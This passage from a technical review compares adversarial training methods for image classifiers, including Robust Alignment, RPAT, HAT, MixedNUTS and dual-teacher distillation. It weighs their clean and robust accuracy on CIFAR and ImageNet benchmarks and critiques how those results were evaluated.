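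The method first uses a separate, adversarially trained network to find the important pixels. It computes how strongly each pixel value affects that network's output and selects the smallest set of pixels that accounts for half of the total gradient. During training, it runs PGD as usual, then removes the perturbation at the selected pixels. At test time, the attacker can still change every pixel.

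| Test budget (AutoAttack) | 0 (clean) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Salient pixels protected | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |

*WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10.*

Protecting the pixels gains 2.2 points of clean accuracy and loses 9.0 points of robustness at 8/255. A smaller fixed budget does better. On Hou and Liu's WideResNet, halving the budget gained twice as much clean accuracy and lost less robustness.

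Redgrave and Czajka report much larger gains on ResNet-18, 8.0 points in clean accuracy and 6.7 in robust accuracy, but these probably reflect a poor baseline. Their ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training has only 74.4% clean accuracy, about nine points less than in the other studies here.

They also tried masks drawn by people, on a dataset of 200 bird species. With a ResNet-50, clean accuracy rose from 34.6% to 52.3%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 4.6% to 5.0%. Friendly adversarial training did slightly better without masks, with 53.2% clean and 5.6% robust accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, however, friendly adversarial training lowered robust accuracy from 45.5% to 24.2% and didn't raise clean accuracy.

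Redgrave and Czajka defend the weaker robustness at 8/255 by arguing that small perturbations are more dangerous. They asked 330 people whether pictures of birds had been altered. People answered correctly over 80% of the time for perturbations of 8/255 but almost always missed those of 1/255. The argument applies only where a person looks at the images, and a smaller fixed budget also protects against small perturbations.

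### One network for many budgets

Hou and Liu vary the budget in training without tying it to the image. Their program draws a budget of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels at random, attacks the image with it, and also gives the number to the network as an input. A small extra network converts the number into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's internal features:

$$h' = (1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot h + B(\varepsilon)$$

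Here h denotes the original features, Γ and B are the learned adjustments, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. The extra parts add 4.6% to the parameter count of a ResNet-18 and almost nothing to its running time. Zero is the most frequent draw, making up 43% of draws for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which favours clean accuracy.

The ResNet-18 has 93.9% clean accuracy with the budget input set to zero, and 45.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 (PGD-20) with the input set to 8/255. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether an image has been attacked, and with the input at zero, robust accuracy at 8/255 is only 11.7%. With the input always at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.4%. That would still be a good result, with clean accuracy 3.4 points higher and robust accuracy 2.1 points higher than a model trained at a fixed 8/255.

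Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the new networks lose their advantage in robustness and fall behind the fixed-budget models. The new ResNet-18 has 25.3% robust accuracy, compared with 31.3% for the fixed-budget model. The new WideResNet-28-10, which was ahead under PGD-20, has 24.5%, compared with 37.5%. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the best fixed-budget model at every budget and under every attack, but in their AutoAttack results it leads only at 1/255.

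## Robust Alignment: smaller budgets near the boundary combined with interpolation

Per-image budgets mostly weaken the attack on images near the network's decision boundary. Other researchers have instead concentrated training on these images. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the budget for such images hardly affects robust accuracy. Its method combines a much smaller budget near the boundary with a new form of interpolation. Compared with plain adversarial training, it raised clean and robust accuracy by an average of just under one point each.

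### Giving boundary images more weight

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, keeps a single budget but counts some images more than others in the loss. Its developers found that even large networks couldn't fit all the attacked training images within 100 epochs. They concluded that a network should spend its limited capacity on the images that are easiest to attack. If an image withstands κ of the K steps in a PGD attack, its weight is

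$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\big]$$

With λ = 0 and ten steps, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the network already misclassifies, 0.5 for one that withstands five steps, and nearly 0 for one that withstands all ten.

On a WideResNet-32-10, GAIRAT raised PGD-20 accuracy at 8/255 from 52.0% to 57.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.9% to 85.8%. The gain in robustness disappeared under better attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's raw scores by ten when computing the attack's gradients. The rescaling doesn't change any prediction, but it reduced GAIRAT's PGD-20 accuracy at the end of training from 53.8% to 43.9%. Plain adversarial training had 46.7%, and rescaling its scores only weakened the attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede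 that GAIRAT doesn't work equally well against all attacks.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, blame the step count, which takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. Their method, MAIL, uses the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, measured on the attacked image. The smaller this margin, the larger the weight. They also tested several methods with AutoAttack:

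| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.9% | 44.9% |
| GAIRAT | 83.2% | 33.4% |
| MAIL with plain adversarial training | 84.5% | 44.2% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 48.1% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.8% | 50.6% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 88.0% | 43.9% |

MAIL improves robustness only when combined with TRADES, and that combination lowers clean accuracy by about two points. Friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack early on images near the boundary, raises clean accuracy by three points and lowers robustness by one. For clean accuracy, weakening the attack on images near the boundary therefore looks more promising than giving those images a larger weight.

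### Margins that are too large

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argue in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary unnecessarily far from images in some directions, which lowers clean accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the same explanation.

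Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled examples. If r is the perturbation that the attack finds for image x, the helper example is x + 2r, which lies twice as far away. Its label ŷ is the class that a standard network assigns to x + r, usually a wrong one. HAT adds a third term to the TRADES loss:

$$L(f(x),y) + \beta\,D\big(f(x),f(x+r)\big) + \gamma\,L\big(f(x+2r),\hat y\big)$$

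The second term keeps the prediction stable out to x + r. The third pushes the prediction at x + 2r toward a different class, so the boundary should end up somewhere between the two points. Adversarial vertex mixup also trains on the line out to x + 2r, but the label it uses at x + 2r is spread evenly over all classes.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, HAT reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 49.1% under AutoAttack. Both figures are about one point higher than the TRADES results in the table, although the training recipes differ. Hameed and Buesser (2022) report in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* that helper examples can also recover clean accuracy in methods designed to prevent overfitting, without lowering robust accuracy.

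Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to the definition of robust error itself. Suppose that a blurry picture has a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog, and that a permitted perturbation changes these chances to 50% each. The usual definition demands the original 60–40 prediction for both pictures. A model that knew the true probabilities everywhere would therefore not have the lowest possible robust error. They propose to compare each prediction with the true probabilities for the perturbed image x′ instead:

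$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} D\big(p(y\mid x'),\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

Here B(x) contains every image within the budget, p is the true probability and p_θ is the model's. The most accurate model is now also the most robust by definition. But the training labels cover only the original images, so nobody knows the correct target for a perturbed image, and training has to approximate it.

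### Changing the budget for boundary images only

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested how much boundary images contribute to robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 but left misclassified images unperturbed, as in MMA training. They called an image a boundary image if the network classified it correctly but an attack with a tenth of the budget, 0.8/255, could change the prediction. In further runs they cut the budget for boundary images to 0.8/255 or to zero, and then did the same for the other correctly classified images.

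Cutting the perturbation budget for boundary images left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Clean accuracy varied, and a suitable small perturbation improved it. Cutting the budget for the other images greatly reduced robustness. The paper plots these results but doesn't list exact figures.

Boundary images are probably rare, which may be part of the explanation. In Lamb and colleagues' tests, an attack at 1/255 flipped about 7% of test images for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Boundary images are also the least likely to withstand an attack at 8/255, however the model is trained. A better control would have cut the budget for an equally small random group of other images. Still, the result agrees with Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' finding that halving the budget for a few low-confidence images raises clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

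More broadly, Wang, Ye and colleagues think that a full-strength attack on a boundary image contains no pattern the network can learn, so it acts as noise and makes the decision boundary needlessly complicated. The network's internal features then no longer change in step with the input, which they call misalignment.

### The definition and the training loss

Let h_ξ(x) be the network's features after layer ξ, and let Δ be the perturbation that turns image x into its attacked version x′. Robust alignment requires, for every layer and every μ between 0 and 1,

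$$h_\xi(x+\mu\Delta)-h_\xi(x) = \mu\,\big(h_\xi(x')-h_\xi(x)\big)$$

If a feature has the value 6 on the clean image and 2 on the attacked one, it should be 4 halfway between them. The perturbation may change the network's features, provided that they change evenly and the final prediction stays the same. However, the definition doesn't require them to change, because constant features also satisfy the equation.

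The training method pursues this goal in two ways, the first of which is a fixed rule for each image's budget. The method attacks each image at 0.8/255 and trains on the result if it fools the network. Otherwise, it trains on a version attacked at 8/255. Unlike Balaji and colleagues' budgets, these don't build up over many epochs. As written, the rule also gives the small budget to images the network already misclassifies, so some of the benefit may come from those.

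The second part is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss. The program makes two views of the image, ẋ and ẍ, by random cropping and flipping, and attacks each one to get ẋ′ and ẍ′. It then blends the attacked views, using a random weight λ as in mixup, and adds

$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(f\big(\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x'\big),\;\; \lambda f(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)f(\ddot x)\Big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one clean view and 0.7 on the other, and λ is 0.5, the target for the blend of the attacked views is 0.8. The term is zero when the network's prediction for the blend matches the target, and it grows as the prediction moves away.

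Robust Alignment blends two views of the same object, whereas ordinary mixup blends different images. The other part of its loss still contains unblended images attacked at full strength. Keeping these images may help preserve robustness, because mixing after the attack shrinks perturbations, which probably weakened interpolated adversarial training.

The theory supports the regulariser only loosely. The definition concerns the line from a clean image to its attacked version, but the regulariser blends two different views. One theorem shows that the regulariser penalises departures from a straight line, but the theorem assumes a budget close to zero. Another uses Uesato and colleagues' result that unlabelled data can close the gap between standard and robust learning. That result requires new, independent examples, and cropped copies of the training images don't qualify.

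### Results without extra data

| Dataset and network | Plain adversarial training | Consistency training | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9 / 46.7 | 83.4 / 47.7 | 83.7 / 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5 / 51.0 | 86.9 / 50.8 | 87.5 / 51.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6 / 25.0 | 58.5 / 25.4 | 58.5 / 25.7 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.0 / 27.3 | 60.8 / 27.7 | 59.9 / 27.8 |
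| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.3 / 17.1 | 46.5 / 17.6 | 46.8 / 17.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.8 / 20.0 | 50.1 / 20.6 | 49.3 / 21.3 |

*Clean accuracy / AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in per cent; averages of three runs.*

Robust Alignment beats plain adversarial training on robust accuracy in every row, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Clean accuracy rises by up to two points, but not at all for the larger network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Consistency training is a fairer baseline because it also attacks two views of each image and trains the network to make similar predictions on both. Robust Alignment's average gain over consistency training is 0.4 points under AutoAttack and zero in clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, the differences in robustness are about as large as the variation between runs.

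RAAT++, a variant with a more complex loss, is more robust on the larger network but has lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reaches 82.8% clean accuracy and 52.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, Wang, Ye and colleagues added the reduced budget and the regulariser separately. Each raised both clean and robust accuracy, and the combination did best. The paper again shows this only as a chart, so it is hard to tell which matters more.

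They also compared Robust Alignment with nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100, using the average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. Robust Alignment came first with 42.1, ahead of MAIL with 41.6 and HAT with 41.5. But HAT does better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, where they didn't include it in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, its ResNet-18 is more than one point ahead in both clean and robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli list 52.6% clean and 18.1% robust accuracy for HAT with a very similar network. That is almost six points more clean accuracy than Robust Alignment, at about the same robustness. Different training recipes may account for some of these differences.

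### The 2025 predecessor

Two members of the group, Wang and Liu, had published a related method in August 2025 in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. They measured how far an attack moves an adversarially trained network's raw scores. The scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed, the reverse of the pattern after standard training. They concluded that the network learns to ignore perturbations on hard images too thoroughly, when it should use them to place the boundary. Another possible explanation is that networks tend to give larger raw scores to images they classify confidently, which leaves more room for the scores to move.

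Their method, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), adds a penalty when the scores z don't change evenly between the clean image x and the attacked image x′. If x̃ is the midpoint between the two images, the penalty is the mean squared difference between z(x̃) − z(x) and z(x′) − z(x̃), up to a constant factor. This matches the 2026 definition of robust alignment more closely than the 2026 regulariser does, though only for the final layer.

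Wang and Liu report the same baseline figures as the 2026 paper for ResNet-18, so the two methods are easy to compare:

| Training (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training with RPAT | 83.2 / 48.0 | 58.2 / 24.9 | 47.7 / 17.8 |
| Robust Alignment | 83.7 / 47.9 | 58.5 / 25.7 | 46.8 / 17.9 |
| Consistency training with RPAT | 84.1 / 49.0 | 60.3 / 26.3 | 49.7 / 18.8 |

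*Clean accuracy / AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in per cent.*

Adding the older penalty to consistency training gives higher clean and robust accuracy than Robust Alignment on all three datasets. The 2026 paper doesn't include this combination in its comparisons.

Both papers also build their methods into ReBAT, a 2023 method that averages the network's weights and lowers the learning rate more gently to limit overfitting. These are the results for a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18:

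| Method | CIFAR-10 | Mean | CIFAR-100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training with weight averaging | 83.5 / 49.9 | 66.7 | 57.3 / 25.8 | 41.5 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.1 / 49.8 | 66.9 | 57.2 / 25.7 | 41.4 |
| ReBAT | 82.1 / 50.7 | 66.4 | 56.1 / 27.6 | 41.9 |
| ReBAT with RPAT | 82.6 / 51.0 | 66.8 | 56.8 / 27.7 | 42.3 |
| ReBAT with Robust Alignment | 82.8 / 51.7 | 67.2 | 56.9 / 28.1 | 42.5 |

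*Clean accuracy / AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in per cent. Distillation trains a network on another network's predictions.*

On CIFAR-10, RPAT leads ReBAT by 0.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.3 points under AutoAttack. On a WideResNet-34-10, the leads are 1.5 and 0.2 points. Wang, Ye and colleagues list slightly lower CIFAR-10 figures for RPAT than the 2025 paper does, 82.3% and 50.8%. With the original figures, Robust Alignment's lead over RPAT shrinks to 0.1 points in clean accuracy and 0.7 under AutoAttack. Some older methods also have worse results in both papers than in their own. MAIL's AutoAttack accuracy is 39.6% in both, 11 points below its best ResNet-18 result.

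### Gains of this size beside those from extra data

Extra training images help much more than Robust Alignment, even on small networks. With additional data, HAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 84.9% to 86.9% and its robust accuracy from 49.1% to 57.1%, although the two networks compared differ slightly. On a WideResNet-28-10, Robust Alignment raised clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points and robust accuracy by 0.8 points over plain adversarial training, while a million generated images raised them by 6.6 and 9.0 points.

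Researchers often exclude extra data to make comparisons fair. This helps isolate the effect of a new loss, but it matters less to someone who just wants a good model. The main obstacle to using generated images is computing time. Robust Alignment also takes considerable computing time, because it attacks two views of each image and needs a further weak attack to find the boundary images.

Small gains would still be valuable if they added to the gains from generated images. Neither paper tests this, but CutMix and diffusion-model features both helped less when combined with generated images, so these gains may shrink too.

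### Averaging clean and robust accuracy

The mean of clean and robust accuracy is the accuracy a model would have if an attacker perturbed half of its inputs. Few applications are likely to face that many attacks. In the last table, ReBAT with Robust Alignment has a better mean on CIFAR-10 than plain adversarial training with weight averaging, but its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if at least 30% of inputs are attacked.

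The mean can also hide large differences. When Hou and Liu halved the training budget, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell by about five points each, so the mean changed by only 0.4 points, about as much as the leads in these papers.

Both papers also report the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b) for clean accuracy a and robust accuracy b, as a measure of balance. It favours robustness, because a small gain in b raises it (a/b)² times as much as the same gain in a. For Robust Alignment's results with ReBAT, one point of robust accuracy counts as much as 2.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, distillation with weight averaging has a higher ordinary mean than RPAT but a lower harmonic mean.

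A curve showing the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy would be more informative than either score. Wang and Liu come closest to measuring one when they raise the training budget from 8/255 to 10/255 partway through training. ReBAT's clean accuracy falls by 4.5 points, while its AutoAttack accuracy rises by only 0.2. If the curve is nearly as flat just below 8/255, a slightly smaller budget for every image could recover more clean accuracy than either new method while losing little robustness. Neither paper tests a smaller uniform budget.

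## Combining a standard and a robust classifier

The methods described so far train a single network to be both accurate and robust. Another option is to train one network normally and another adversarially, then average their predictions. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents one version of this method. On CIFAR-100, its successor, MixedNUTS, gains almost eight points of clean accuracy over its robust network alone and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. The gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are much smaller.

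### Averaging the probabilities

If g(x) contains the class probabilities from the standard network and h(x) those from the robust one, the combined score for class i is

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the robust network. Suppose that α is 0.6, the only classes are cat and dog, and the picture shows a cat:

| Image | Standard network | Robust network | Combination |
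|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.60 |
| Attacked | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 |

*Invented probabilities of "cat".*

On the clean image, the robust network is wrong but not very confident, so the standard network corrects it. On the attacked image, the standard network gives the wrong answer a probability near 1, but the robust network is confident enough to outweigh it. If the robust network had given "cat" only 0.80, the combination would have given "cat" 0.48 and misclassified the image.

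The outcome under attack depends on the robust network's margin, which is its highest class probability minus its second highest. At worst, an attacker can make the standard network completely certain of a wrong class, which adds 1 − α to that class's score. The robust network's lead counts α times. The combination is therefore sure to keep the robust network's prediction if, for every permitted perturbation,

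$$\text{margin} \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

In the example the threshold is 0.67. A probability of 0.90 for "cat" gives a margin of 0.80, which is enough, but a probability of 0.80 gives a margin of only 0.60. If α is below ½, the threshold is above 1 and no margin can reach it. The proof also shows why averaging probabilities is better than averaging raw scores. Raw scores have no upper limit, so an attack on the standard network could outweigh any margin from the robust one.

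Averaging works well only if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in an adversarially trained ResNet-18, whose average margin was 0.77 on the attacked images (PGD-20) it classified correctly and 0.43 on the clean images it got wrong. A standard ResNet-18 had an average margin of 0.998 on the attacked images it got wrong. The group's shorter conference paper, *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023), reports a median margin of 0.93 for correct predictions under attack, so at least half of them are well above the 0.77 average.

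### A separate weight for each image

Adaptive smoothing replaces the fixed α with a weight for each image. A third network, the mixing network, computes this weight from the internal features of the standard and robust networks, which stay frozen while it trains. Ideally it would favour the standard network on clean images and the robust one on most attacked images.

Bai and colleagues prove that some choice of weights makes the combination correct whenever either network is, provided that no perturbed image could belong to two classes. But in the proof, they give all the weight to the standard network exactly when that network is right, which requires knowing the image's correct class. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network can learn such weights.

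The mixing network acts as an attack detector, and an attacker can try to fool it too. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the robust component had 84.9% clean accuracy and 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a mixing network trained on PGD attacks, the combination had 92.1% clean accuracy and 57.1% under PGD-20, but only 40.0% under AutoAttack. Training the mixing network on AutoAttack's own PGD variants raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 42.8%, about ten points below the robust component's accuracy.

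Even so, this combination probably does better than training with a smaller perturbation budget. Its clean accuracy is 91.5%. At that clean accuracy, Hou and Liu's trade-off curve for plain adversarial training shows about 37% robust accuracy under the weaker PGD-20 attack.

### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) returned to a fixed α and changed the confidence of the two networks instead. It gives the standard network's preferred class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. This makes the standard network's correct predictions on clean images count for more, and it does little extra harm under attack because that network is already almost certain when an attack fools it. The combination then picks the robust network's preferred class if the robust network gives that class a probability more than (1 − α)/α above the one it gives the standard network's choice. Otherwise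 it picks the standard network's choice.

The robust network's raw scores go through a transformation that widens large margins and narrows small ones. The program first rescales the scores for each image to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computes

$$u = \mathrm{GELU}(\bar z + c), \qquad z' = s\cdot \mathrm{sgn}(u)\,|u|^{p}$$

for each rescaled score z̄. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. The power p then enlarges high scores much more than low ones, and s sets the overall scale. With c = −1, p = 3 and s = 0.5, and with negative values set to exactly zero for simplicity, the effect on two invented images is:

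| Rescaled scores for ten classes | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for one class, −0.33 for the other nine | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 2.05 and 1.95 for two classes, −0.5 for the other eight | 0.038 | 0.022 |

The transformation almost never changes which class comes first, so the robust network's own accuracy stays the same. Choosing s, p, c and α requires no training:

1. Record the robust network's scores on the clean images it gets wrong, from a set of 1,000.
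2. Attack the robust network on the same set, looking for the perturbation that gives the smallest margin, and record its scores on the images it still gets right.
3. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, find the margin that 98.5% of these attacked images reach. This becomes the threshold, and it determines α.
4. Count the clean mistakes from step 1 whose margin is above the threshold, since the standard network can't correct them. Choose the combination with the fewest.

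For ImageNet, the share in step 3 is 99%. The attack takes about an hour on one GPU for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet, and the search takes under ten seconds on a laptop. A user who later wants more clean accuracy can lower the required share and repeat only the search.

On CIFAR-100, α was 0.986, which gives a threshold of only 0.014. About half of the robust network's mistakes on clean images were still above it. In a test on 1,000 images, plain averaging had 77.6% clean accuracy and 39.9% robust accuracy, while MixedNUTS had 82.8% and 41.6%.

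The 1,000 images come from the same test sets used for the final results, which could inflate those results. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy was about the same on the remaining test images. On ImageNet, it was 1.4 points lower on clean images and 2.9 points lower under attack. Bai and colleagues attribute this drop to the small number of images per class.

### Accuracy beside the robust component

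| Dataset and method | Standard component, clean | Robust component | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 98.5 | 93.3 / 70.7 | 95.2 / 68.1 |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 98.5 | 93.3 / 71.1 | 95.2 / 69.7 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 91.4 | 75.2 / 42.7 | 85.2 / 38.7 |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 91.4 | 75.2 / 42.7 | 83.1 / 41.8 |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 86.2 | 78.9 / 59.6 | 81.5 / 58.5 |

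*Clean accuracy / AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent, at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The standard components have zero accuracy under AutoAttack.*

MixedNUTS recovers about half of the difference in clean accuracy between its standard and robust classifiers on CIFAR-100, and just over a third on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing gains two more points of clean accuracy on that dataset but loses four points of robust accuracy.

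The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive, with a gain of 1.9 points in clean accuracy and a loss of 1.4 points in robustness. Wang, Pang and colleagues got about the same ratio of gain to loss from a single network by lowering the TRADES weight β from 5 to 2, although they started from a smaller and less accurate network.

Bunzel says MixedNUTS has the smallest clean-accuracy gap of any CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, 4.27 points behind the best undefended model. That seems to be the gap for adaptive smoothing. The best undefended model has 99.50% clean accuracy, and RobustBench lists adaptive smoothing at 95.23% and MixedNUTS at 95.19%, so MixedNUTS is 4.31 points behind. Wu and colleagues' newer ViT-L/2, a single adversarially trained network, is only 3.7 points behind.

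Some of the gain comes from extra data. The standard component on CIFAR is a ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, while the robust component learned from CIFAR images and images generated from them. But combining two networks also helps when both are trained with the same TRADES recipe. Bai and colleagues averaged two WideResNet-34-10 networks, one with β = 0 (standard training) and one with β = 6. Varying α gave a curve of clean against robust accuracy well above that of single networks trained with intermediate β. The curve also passed through the 89.2% clean accuracy and 53.7% accuracy under PGD-20 that they got with their own version of Balaji and colleagues' per-image budgets, and continued to about 92.5% and 50%.

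The combination has twice as many parameters as either network, so the MixedNUTS experiments include a TRADES network of that size. It did no better than the smaller TRADES network, but it used the same training settings, which may not have suited a larger network.

### Attacks on the whole combination

An attack on only one component would be a weak test of the combined classifier. In Bai and colleagues' experiments with a fixed α above 0.55, perturbations aimed at either network alone did less damage than perturbations aimed at the average. For adaptive smoothing, they therefore gave AutoAttack the gradients of all three networks and added an attack designed to shift the weight towards the standard network. The added attack lowered robust accuracy only from 42.8% to 42.7% in the CIFAR-10 experiment and from 32.9% to 32.8% in a similar one on CIFAR-100. For the stronger combinations in the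 table, they report only AutoAttack results without the added attack.

MixedNUTS is harder to test. Its standard component outputs only ones and zeros, so small changes to the image usually don't change that output and its gradient is zero, which is a form of gradient masking. Bai and colleagues instead compute gradients on a smooth substitute, which uses the standard network's ordinary probabilities and mostly bypasses the transformation of the robust network's scores. They then check whether the real combination misclassifies the perturbed images.

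The choice of substitute affected the measured robustness. When the gradients went through the full transformation, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 appeared to be 43.0%, but the gradient-free Square Attack made the model misclassify 12 images that the other attacks had missed. With the bypass, robust accuracy fell to 41.8% and Square Attack caused no further errors. A second way of bypassing the transformation gave almost the same results: 70.1%, 41.9% and 58.6% on the three datasets. RobustBench lists 41.8% as the best known estimate of the model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

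These attacks come from the developers of the defence, and someone else might find a stronger one. But because of the margin condition, an attack can succeed only on images where the robust network is wrong or its margin falls below the threshold. Outside researchers can therefore estimate the worst case by attacking the robust network alone.

The margins used for tuning were slightly too optimistic. MixedNUTS should keep at least 98.5% of the robust component's robust accuracy on CIFAR and 99% on ImageNet, but it kept about 98% on each dataset, probably because step 2 attacks the robust network before the transformation. When Bai and colleagues attacked the transformed CIFAR-100 network instead and recalculated the threshold, the share of clean mistakes that the standard network couldn't correct rose from 50% to 67%. Strictly meeting the target would therefore reduce the gain in clean accuracy.

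### Running cost and choice of components

Both networks have to process every image. This doubles the computation only if they are about equally large:

| Dataset | Robust component | MixedNUTS | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 121 | 151 | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78 | 108 | 39% |
| ImageNet | 68 | 137 | 101% |

*Billions of operations per image.*

Memory use grows more, since the parameter count nearly doubles on all three datasets. MixedNUTS itself needs no training, but its robust component does, and on CIFAR that training used 50 million generated images.

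The robust component also limits the result, because the standard components have no accuracy under AutoAttack and can't be expected to add robustness. A robust network with high accuracy but low confidence under attack is a poor choice. Bai and colleagues suspect that networks defended by randomised smoothing have this problem. The standard component is easier to replace, because the tuning doesn't depend on it and the combination uses only its predicted class.

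### Distilling two teachers into one network

Distillation avoids the extra computation at test time by training a single network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of other networks, its teachers. Robust self-training is similar in that it trains the robust model on a standard model's pseudo-labels. Dual-teacher distillation uses a standard teacher for clean images and a robust teacher for attacked ones. Unlike with MixedNUTS, changing the balance between clean and robust accuracy requires retraining the student.

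Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, added a standard teacher to an earlier method called information bottleneck distillation (IBD). An information bottleneck keeps the features that help predict the label and discards other details of the image. IBD approximates this by matching the student's internal features to those of a robust teacher. The new version, joint distillation, minimises

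$$(1-w)\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),\,p_{\text{std}}) + b\,F_{\text{std}}\big] + w\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),\,p_{\text{rob}}) + b\,F_{\text{rob}}\big]$$

Here f is the student, x is the clean image and x′ is its attacked version. CE is the cross-entropy between the student's probabilities and those of the standard teacher (p_std) or the robust teacher (p_rob), and each F measures the difference between the student's features and that teacher's. The weights are w = 0.9 and b = 0.8, so most of the weight goes to the robust teacher.

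| Training (ResNet-18) | Teachers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | None | 83.4 / 47.8 | 56.2 / 25.5 |
| IBD | Robust | 83.6 / 51.8 | 58.3 / 29.0 |
| Joint distillation | Standard and robust | 84.0 / 51.9 | 59.5 / 28.8 |
| B-MTARD | Standard and robust | 89.5 / 45.1 | 65.3 / 23.1 |

*Clean accuracy / AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in per cent.*

The standard teacher adds very little. IBD doesn't use one, and with w = 0.85 it reaches 83.7% clean accuracy and 52.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as joint distillation. The benefit is larger when the student has 21 million parameters instead of 11 million. Joint distillation then has 1.2 points more clean accuracy than IBD and 0.2 points less robust accuracy. Joint distillation takes about 1.5 times as long to train as IBD.

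B-MTARD, an earlier dual-teacher method, adjusts the weight of each teacher during training so that the student learns from both at a similar pace. It recovers much more clean accuracy than joint distillation, but Takahashi and colleagues rank it lower by the harmonic mean, which strongly favours robustness. Compared with plain adversarial training, B-MTARD gains 6.1 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and loses 2.6 points of robustness.

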